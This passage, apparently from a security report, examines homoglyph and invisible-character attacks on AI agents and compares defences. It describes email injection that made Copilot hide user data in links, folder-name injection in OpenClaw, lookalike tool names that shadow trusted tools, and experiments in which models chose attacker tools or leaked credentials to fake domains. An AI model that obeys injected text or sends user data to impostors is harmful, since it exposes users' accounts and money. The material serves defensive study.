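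A model can also write hidden text. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a 2024 demonstration in which instructions in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot place invisible text inside a link that would look ordinary to the user. The aim was to carry personal information out of the user's account, though no actual theft was involved. The researcher recommended that Microsoft stop Copilot from interpreting or displaying invisible characters.

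OpenClaw had a related flaw, which OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) dates to February. The assistant copied the name of its current folder into the model's instructions without removing invisible or control characters, so a folder name containing them could add instructions. The attacker first had to get OpenClaw to run inside that folder. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, whereas the confusable flaw was rated low. The difference makes sense because injected text could change the agent's behavior in general, while the confusable text could only widen one list of commands. The remedy is to remove such characters before the name reaches the model.

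### The phishing campaign that used the same characters

The largest documented use of these characters, which Microsoft (2026) described on 3 September, was unrelated to agents. Microsoft's researchers had written a detection rule for Microsoft Defender for Office 365, the company's email security product, to find messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The first version kept flagging legitimate emails that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales, because those three emoji use the same invisible characters. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless.

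The rule matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, and heavy use continued on weekdays until 15 May. About 96% of the matches came from a campaign offering business loans and credit.

The researchers found no instructions to an AI in the sample of messages they examined, and the fraud did not require the recipient to have an AI assistant. The attackers had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get past email filters, while leaving the offer readable so that it could still tempt the recipient. A filter that searched for the exact word would miss the altered version, and one based on machine learning might receive unfamiliar tokens.

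The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own filter. Checks that didn't rely on the invisible characters, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. Microsoft sells this filter, and the figure doesn't cover other companies' filters. One per cent of the peak day's volume would be almost 24,000 messages, although the rule for invisible characters may have caught many of those.

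The attackers sent most of the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters do not change its moderation system's verdict on a message. If so, the system might have accepted the same loan offers in plain text, in which case the attackers did not need the invisible characters to get past it.

The wider campaign began before the attackers adopted the invisible characters and continued after they dropped them. Microsoft does not explain why the attackers stopped using them. Perhaps the characters made the emails easier to detect, since legitimate mail rarely contains them outside those three flags.

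### How many cases turned on a homoglyph?

Only one confirmed attack, the imitation of `juanblanco`, depended on a true homoglyph, and it targeted people. If the term covers only letters from different scripts, no confirmed attack depended on one. The scam page used Cyrillic letters as one of many disguises and is not known to have succeeded, and no known attack has exploited the OpenClaw flaw.

Few homoglyph attacks on agents have been documented, probably in large part because they are rare. The thieves in the Cursor case succeeded before they imitated anyone's name, and the attackers behind the DeBank site bought a different domain ending. An attacker can also copy a tool's name exactly, which worked well in the misbinding experiments.

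Weak detection makes it hard to say how rare the attacks are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes how Google searched for injected instructions, drawing on two to three billion crawled pages a month. The search concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums, and left out social media. Because it looked for commands, it could easily have missed a lookalike site that contained none. It also didn't cover private inboxes or agents' tool calls.

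Homoglyphs are harder to search for than the invisible characters used in the phishing campaign. Almost any unexplained use of invisible characters is suspicious, but a rule that flagged every Cyrillic letter would match all Russian email. An investigator reading an agent's log may also mistake a lookalike for the familiar name it imitates. If the model silently corrected the spelling, the log of its calls won't contain the lookalike.

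Imprecise reporting leads to both overcounting and undercounting of attacks. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry on the Zscaler findings, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that agents made unauthorized payments and that users lost money, but Zscaler reported such payments only in its sandbox. The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated.

Research papers can also give the impression that homoglyph attacks on agents have occurred in practice. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists homoglyphs among the ways to hide instructions in a tool's description, then states that the attacks it lists "are not purely theoretical". The two real incidents it cites involved an ordinary prompt injection and a flaw that let a malicious server run commands, and neither depended on a lookalike character. The paper also describes homoglyphs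 as invisible to human reviewers, which confuses them with invisible characters.

A search of vulnerability databases can miss a case or count it more than once. Snyk's *Interpretation Conflict Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.3.1* (2026) lists no CVE number for OpenClaw's confusable flaw, so anyone who searched only the main public catalogue by number would miss it. The same flaw has entries in several other databases, so a careless count would include it more than once. Attack reports also overlap. One website selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists.

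More is known about attacks through web pages than through tool names. Companies that have searched the web for attacks on agents mostly found ones that used plain text and persuasion. Nobody appears to have published a comparable search of tool registries or agents' call logs, so the absence of known cases there is much weaker evidence that attackers aren't using lookalikes.

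## Which defences work, and where should they sit?

Nobody appears to have tested the main defences against the same lookalike strings in a working agent. This gap matters less for exact string comparison, whose result follows from the definition of the check, than for warnings, because only an experiment can show how a model or a person reacts to them.

To compare the defences, suppose an agent has a tool called `get_weather` from a server that its user trusts. The user then connects a second server, run by an attacker, that offers a tool with the same name, description and inputs. The user also receives an email linking to `exаmple.com`, spelled with a Cyrillic "а", and asks the agent to summarise the page.

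### Two names and four checkpoints

The software around the model could check these names at four points.

| Checkpoint | `exаmple.com` in the email | The second `get_weather` |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a tool | The address has not arrived yet | A check for duplicate names catches it |
| Reading text | A mixed-script check or a skeleton comparison flags it | The email doesn't mention the tool |
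| Before dispatching a call | An allowlist blocks it | A check of which server will receive the call catches it |
| Asking a person | Punycode or a warning reveals it | A reliable label for the server reveals it |

Inspecting characters at any of these points won't detect the second `get_weather`, because its name has the same ASCII characters as the genuine one.

The check before dispatch is the most valuable because the exact string the model wrote and the server that would receive it are both available, and the call has not yet been sent. A check on incoming text can miss an address the model reads from a screenshot, or one whose spelling the model changes when it writes the call. An approval box also comes after the model has written the call, but it depends on a person's attention.

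Earlier checks can still keep many attacks from getting that far. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks on the Model Context Protocol by the earliest component that could stop each one, and names a second component as a fallback. It assigns the main responsibility for stopping imitations of tool and package names to registries, which list tools and servers for people to install. A registry can protect all its users at once, but it reviews what the developer submits, so it can miss a rug pull, in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. Users can also connect to a server that no registry has reviewed, so the client needs its own checks.

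In the same study, Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare 13 security tools for the protocol and credit about half of them with covering tool shadowing, in which a malicious tool imitates a trusted one. They judged coverage by what each security tool is built to do and did not measure how many imitations it catches.

### Comparing the string checks

Four common checks give different results on the same names.

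| Check | `exаmple` (Cyrillic "а") | `exarnple` | Exact copy of `example` | A genuine name in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII-only rule | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| NFKC normalization | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | Usually leaves unchanged |
| Mixed-script warning | Flags | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Skeleton comparison with `example` | Flags | Flags | Accepts | Accepts, unless it looks like `example` |

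An ASCII-only rule suits tool names. It is simple to enforce, and a Russian developer loses little because the tool's display title can still be in Russian. The check in the Model Context Protocol's official Python SDK already returns whether a name is valid, along with any warnings, so a client could refuse tools with invalid names. Users in *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs* report that OpenAI's API has a stricter pattern.

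The same rule would do much more damage to account or domain names, because it would exclude everyone who writes their name in Cyrillic, Greek or Chinese characters. A mixed-script warning is better there. It accepts ordinary Russian names, flags the Cyrillic letter in `exаmple`, and doesn't need a list of names to protect, but it misses `exarnple` and lookalikes written wholly in Cyrillic.

NFKC is useful mainly as preparation for the other checks, because it converts styled letters to ordinary ones.

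### The comparison rule

The skeleton comparison can be written as a rule for a new name X and a list of protected names P:

flag X if skeleton(X) = skeleton(P) and X ≠ P, for any P on the list

`exаmple` and `example` are different strings with the same skeleton, `exarnple`, so the software flags the new name. The rule would also have flagged the publisher name in the Cursor case if `juanblanco` was on the list. The capital "I" in `juanbIanco` has the prototype "l", so the two names have the same skeleton.

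That result depends on the order of the steps. If the software converted the name to lowercase first, the "I" would become "i" and the match would disappear. The chat server Ergo computes the skeleton first for this reason, as paultendo reports. The Unicode Consortium recommends avoiding capitals in identifiers where possible, which would also defeat the trick, because the fake publisher would have appeared as `juanbianco`, which a person could tell apart from the real one.

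The rule can't catch an exact copy, because X and P are then the same string and the second condition fails. Without that condition, the software would flag the genuine tool as well. Distinguishing the copy from the genuine tool requires information about who provides each one. A client with that information could flag a name whenever the skeletons match and either the string or the provider differs. Two honest servers that both offer `search` would also trigger this rule, so renaming the tools would be a better response than blocking one.

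#### How many false alarms?

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the list of protected names. An agent could protect a few dozen, such as its connected tools, the user's contacts and the sites where the user has accounts. Few unrelated names would match one of these by accident. A program without a list can only check whether a name has any lookalike, and the Unicode Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate names. The Consortium gives no false-alarm rate, and nobody seems to have published one for agents.

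Developers can also reduce false alarms by editing Unicode's table, but the check may then miss some lookalikes. Ergo removed the mapping from "m" to "rn", so its modified check would no longer match `exarnple` with `example`.

The Unicode Consortium suggests treating a flag at registration as a "soft no", which the applicant can appeal by giving more information. For lookups of existing names, it recommends using the flag as one factor in deciding whether to warn the user. Some domain registries go further and treat lookalike names as blocked variants, so registering one prevents anyone else from registering the other. This is fair only if the genuine owner registers first. If a client applied this rule to tools, an attacker's server that the user had connected earlier could block the real one.

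### Allowing only known destinations

An allowlist names the destinations that an agent may contact. Suppose it contains only `example.com`. If the model mistakes a lookalike address in an email for the genuine one and writes a call to open it, the software refuses the call because the address doesn't exactly match the entry on the list.

The allowlist works even though the model was fooled. The software doesn't have to recognise the address as an imitation, so gaps in Unicode's table don't matter. The allowlist also blocks `exarnple.com`, and it would block a correctly spelled name with the wrong domain ending, like the fake DeBank site. A blocklist is much weaker because nobody can list every domain an attacker might register.

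Allowlists are already in use. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a setting that restricts the pages Claude can fetch to chosen domains, and Docker offers a similar setting for its agent. Anthropic's tool also fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This stops a model from sending private data to an attacker in an address it makes up. It doesn't stop the agent from following the link in the email, because the address enters the conversation when the agent reads the message. The developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the allowlist a much stronger mechanism. He was writing about data theft, but the argument applies to lookalikes too.

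Anthropic warns that lookalike characters can get past domain filters. It advises developers to use ASCII-only entries where possible, test their filters with lookalike names, and check the lists regularly for suspicious characters. It publishes no test results with this advice, but the weakness is real, because an administrator might copy a lookalike from a web page into the allowlist, which would then admit the attacker and block the genuine site. An ASCII-only list prevents this and can still include Russian sites, because every internationalized domain can also be written in ASCII as Punycode. The administrator can record the original spelling in a comment beside the Punycode.

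#### The string checked must be the string used

Anthropic also cautions that different programs may normalize Unicode in addresses differently. Suppose a developer tries to improve the allowlist by converting lookalike letters to Latin before the check. The lookalike becomes `example.com`, which is on the list, so the software approves it. If the software then opens the original address, it connects to the attacker's site. Without the conversion, the allowlist would have blocked that address.

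OpenClaw's confusable flaw had a similar cause, since two parts of the program interpreted one description differently. A safer procedure for web addresses is:

1. Parse the address once and convert its domain to Punycode, which gives `xn--exmple-4nf.com`.
2. Compare the result with the allowlist.
3. Connect to that same converted domain, without going back to the text the model wrote.
4. Repeat the check whenever the site redirects to another address.

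An allowed site can redirect the agent to another site. When this happens, Docker's fetch tool removes any headers the developer added, since these may contain credentials. Docker still recommends an allowlist as the strongest guarantee against leaking credentials by accident.

#### What an allowlist costs

An allowlist ensures that requests go only to approved sites, but not that the content there is trustworthy. In both Docker's and Anthropic's products, an entry for `example.com` also covers its subdomains. One of Docker's examples allows subdomains of githubusercontent.com, which serve files uploaded by ordinary GitHub users. Anthropic lets developers narrow an entry to part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`.

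The larger drawback of restricting an agent to listed sites is that it becomes less useful. An agent that researches questions on the open web can't do its job if it can read only a short list of sites. Its developer could instead let it read any page but allow it to log in, pay or upload files only at listed addresses. This protects the user's accounts and money, but the agent may still read inaccurate information.

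Enforcing the list in software is more reliable than giving it to the model as advice. In CredLeakBench, the login experiment described earlier, GPT-5.6-luna sometimes leaked account details even when it had the official domain or a tool for checking it. Software that submitted the details only to the official domain would have prevented every leak to any other domain.

### Binding a tool to its provider

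An allowlist of tool names would accept the second `get_weather`, because that name is on the list. The client has to identify the provider as well.

Anbiaee and colleagues propose adding a verified provider to the metadata that a client holds for each tool, such as its name, description and input format. They suggest four mechanisms for this but tested none.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Status |
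|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tool list | The holder of a particular key approved this list, and nobody has altered it since | The key belongs to the company the user has in mind | Proposed |
| Stable identifier tied to a verified provider | The tool comes from the same provider as before | The provider is honest | Proposed, though some clients use simpler name prefixes |
| Hash of the input format | The inputs have not changed since the user approved the tool | Who published the tool | Proposed, though at least one scanner pins trusted tools |
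| Enforcement in the client | A call can go only to the provider on record | The user trusted the right provider to begin with | Proposed |

A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different value. Hashing a tool's input format can therefore detect later changes to it, which are possible because a server can revise its tools at any time. The hash wouldn't distinguish the two weather tools by itself, because an attacker who copies the input format exactly gets the same value. A hash that also covered the name and description would detect more changes. The scanner MCP-Scan already does something similar by pinning trusted tools, according to Rostamzadeh and colleagues. Neither hashing nor pinning reveals a tool that keeps the same metadata but starts to behave differently.

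Enforcement makes the other three useful. When the user connects the trusted server, the client would record the server's verified identity and attach it to each of the server's tools. The second `get_weather` would then have a different identifier from the first. If the user had chosen the first server for weather, the client would block weather calls to the second, even if the model selected that server's tool.

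The client still has to identify which provider the user wants, and a request such as "What's the weather in New York?" doesn't name one. A client could let the user choose a default provider for each kind of task and require the user's approval before using any other.

Provider identity often depends on a domain name, which an attacker can imitate. A user who connects to a server at `exаmple.com` gets a properly verified connection to the wrong provider. The string checks are therefore worth running both when a user adds a server and when the agent opens a link.

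#### What clients do today

The closest common practice is to put a server's label in front of each tool name, as the Model Context Protocol suggests. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced this as an option in its agent framework, with the developer setting a prefix for each server. The client uses the prefix to route each call, but the prefix doesn't verify the server, and its reliability depends on whoever chose it.

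Prefixes might also help the model choose the right tool, since the attacker's tool in the misbinding experiment succeeded much less often when it had an unrelated name. But two prefixed names would still both end in `get_weather`, and the experiment didn't test names that share an ending. Even an unrelated name did not protect every model from false claims of official approval.

The protocol does bind credentials to providers. The software vendor ForgeCode explains that, since June 2025, clients must request access tokens that are each tied to one server. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July 2026 release added advice to verify who issued a credential and tie the credential to that issuer. These measures make it harder to misuse a credential for the trusted weather server elsewhere, but they don't stop the model from choosing the attacker's `get_weather`, which can have its own valid credentials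 or require none.

### What should an approval box show?

The draft rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* cover one kind of approval in detail, where a server asks the client to send the user to a web page, for instance to enter an access key. The client must identify the server, show the full address, and get the user's consent before opening it. It should also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those containing Punycode.

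A client could obey every mandatory rule and still mislead the user by showing the full address with its Cyrillic letter. Highlighting the domain wouldn't help, because the highlighted name looks right. The recommended warning would help, but only if the client first converts the address to Punycode, because the unconverted `exаmple.com` contains a Cyrillic letter and no Punycode.

Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* disagree with the protocol about showing full addresses. They recommend leaving out everything after the domain, because an attacker can put misleading text there, such as "example.com" in the path of an address that leads elsewhere. But a person approving an agent's request may need to see the rest of the address, since it could contain private data. Showing the full address with the domain highlighted seems a reasonable compromise.

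Punycode is a poor warning for people who don't know what it means. When the comparison rule flags an address, the client could instead warn that it resembles `example.com` but leads to a different site. This would also protect Russian names on the user's list. No published test appears to measure how many people would notice such a warning in an approval box or act on it.

For a tool call, the box should identify the receiving server by the label the user chose when connecting it. The server supplies the tool's title and icon, so they are not evidence of its identity. The Model Context Protocol's requirement to identify the server applies to requests for information, not to ordinary tool calls.

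### Rewriting text or flagging names

Some developers prefer to remove lookalikes before the model reads the text. paultendo recommends converting them to Latin letters as soon as text enters the system. Keyword filters can then match their target words, a search for "liability" works again, and later programs receive ordinary text. paultendo's library can process 10,000 characters in under a millisecond.

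In paultendo's contract test, the conversion also cut the token count from 5.2 times the normal level back to normal. This is the clearest measured benefit of rewriting, but an unsurprising one, since the conversion restored an English document to its original letters.

The evidence about filters is weaker. paultendo cites a study by Sarabamoun in which lookalikes from other scripts were the most effective special-character attack on seven models, with a success rate of 58.7%. This figure probably reflects the models more than any filter, because the rate ranged from 10% for one model to 92% for another, and a keyword filter would give the same result whichever model it protected. paultendo nevertheless presents it as the rate at which lookalikes get past filters. paultendo also states that bypassing the filter "becomes impossible" after rewriting, which can't be right for characters missing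 from the library's table.

Rewriting has to happen before the filter runs. If it happens afterwards, the filter misses the disguised instruction and the model receives it with the disguise removed.

#### Damage to other languages

The stricter of the library's two settings replaces every character that has a Latin lookalike in its table, which damages text in other scripts, such as Cyrillic and Greek. The Russian word "да" ("yes") would keep its first letter, but its second would become a Latin "a". The word would look the same on screen, but a search for the correct spelling would no longer find it. It would also become a mixed-script string, which other security checks treat as suspicious.

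The milder default setting changes characters only in words that already contain Latin letters, so it leaves "да" alone and corrects `exаmple`. It also leaves words written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes unchanged, and it could damage legitimate mixtures, such as a Latin brand name with a Russian grammatical ending. paultendo reports no measurements of either setting on Russian, Greek or mixed-language documents.

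Even the milder setting is risky for identifiers because, like a model's silent corrections, it can hide an attempted deception or direct the agent to somebody else's account. The Unicode Consortium rules out using its mappings this way.

#### Leaving prose alone

A safer design keeps the original text and checks only the identifiers in it. The Unicode Consortium notes that excluding characters from identifiers doesn't affect those characters' use in ordinary documents. Its email profile suggests, for example, marking a suspicious address with a wavy underline or not turning it into a link.

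An agent's software could do the same with the email about `exаmple.com`, passing the message to the model unchanged with a note that the address resembles a protected name. If the model made the call anyway, the allowlist would still block it. The note might help some models more than others, as the official domain did in the ClaimMirage experiment.

Keyword filters can still benefit from rewriting if they inspect a converted copy that the software then discards. The model would receive the original text, so a document full of lookalikes would still use just as many tokens. An operator can limit this by capping the tokens it accepts per document.
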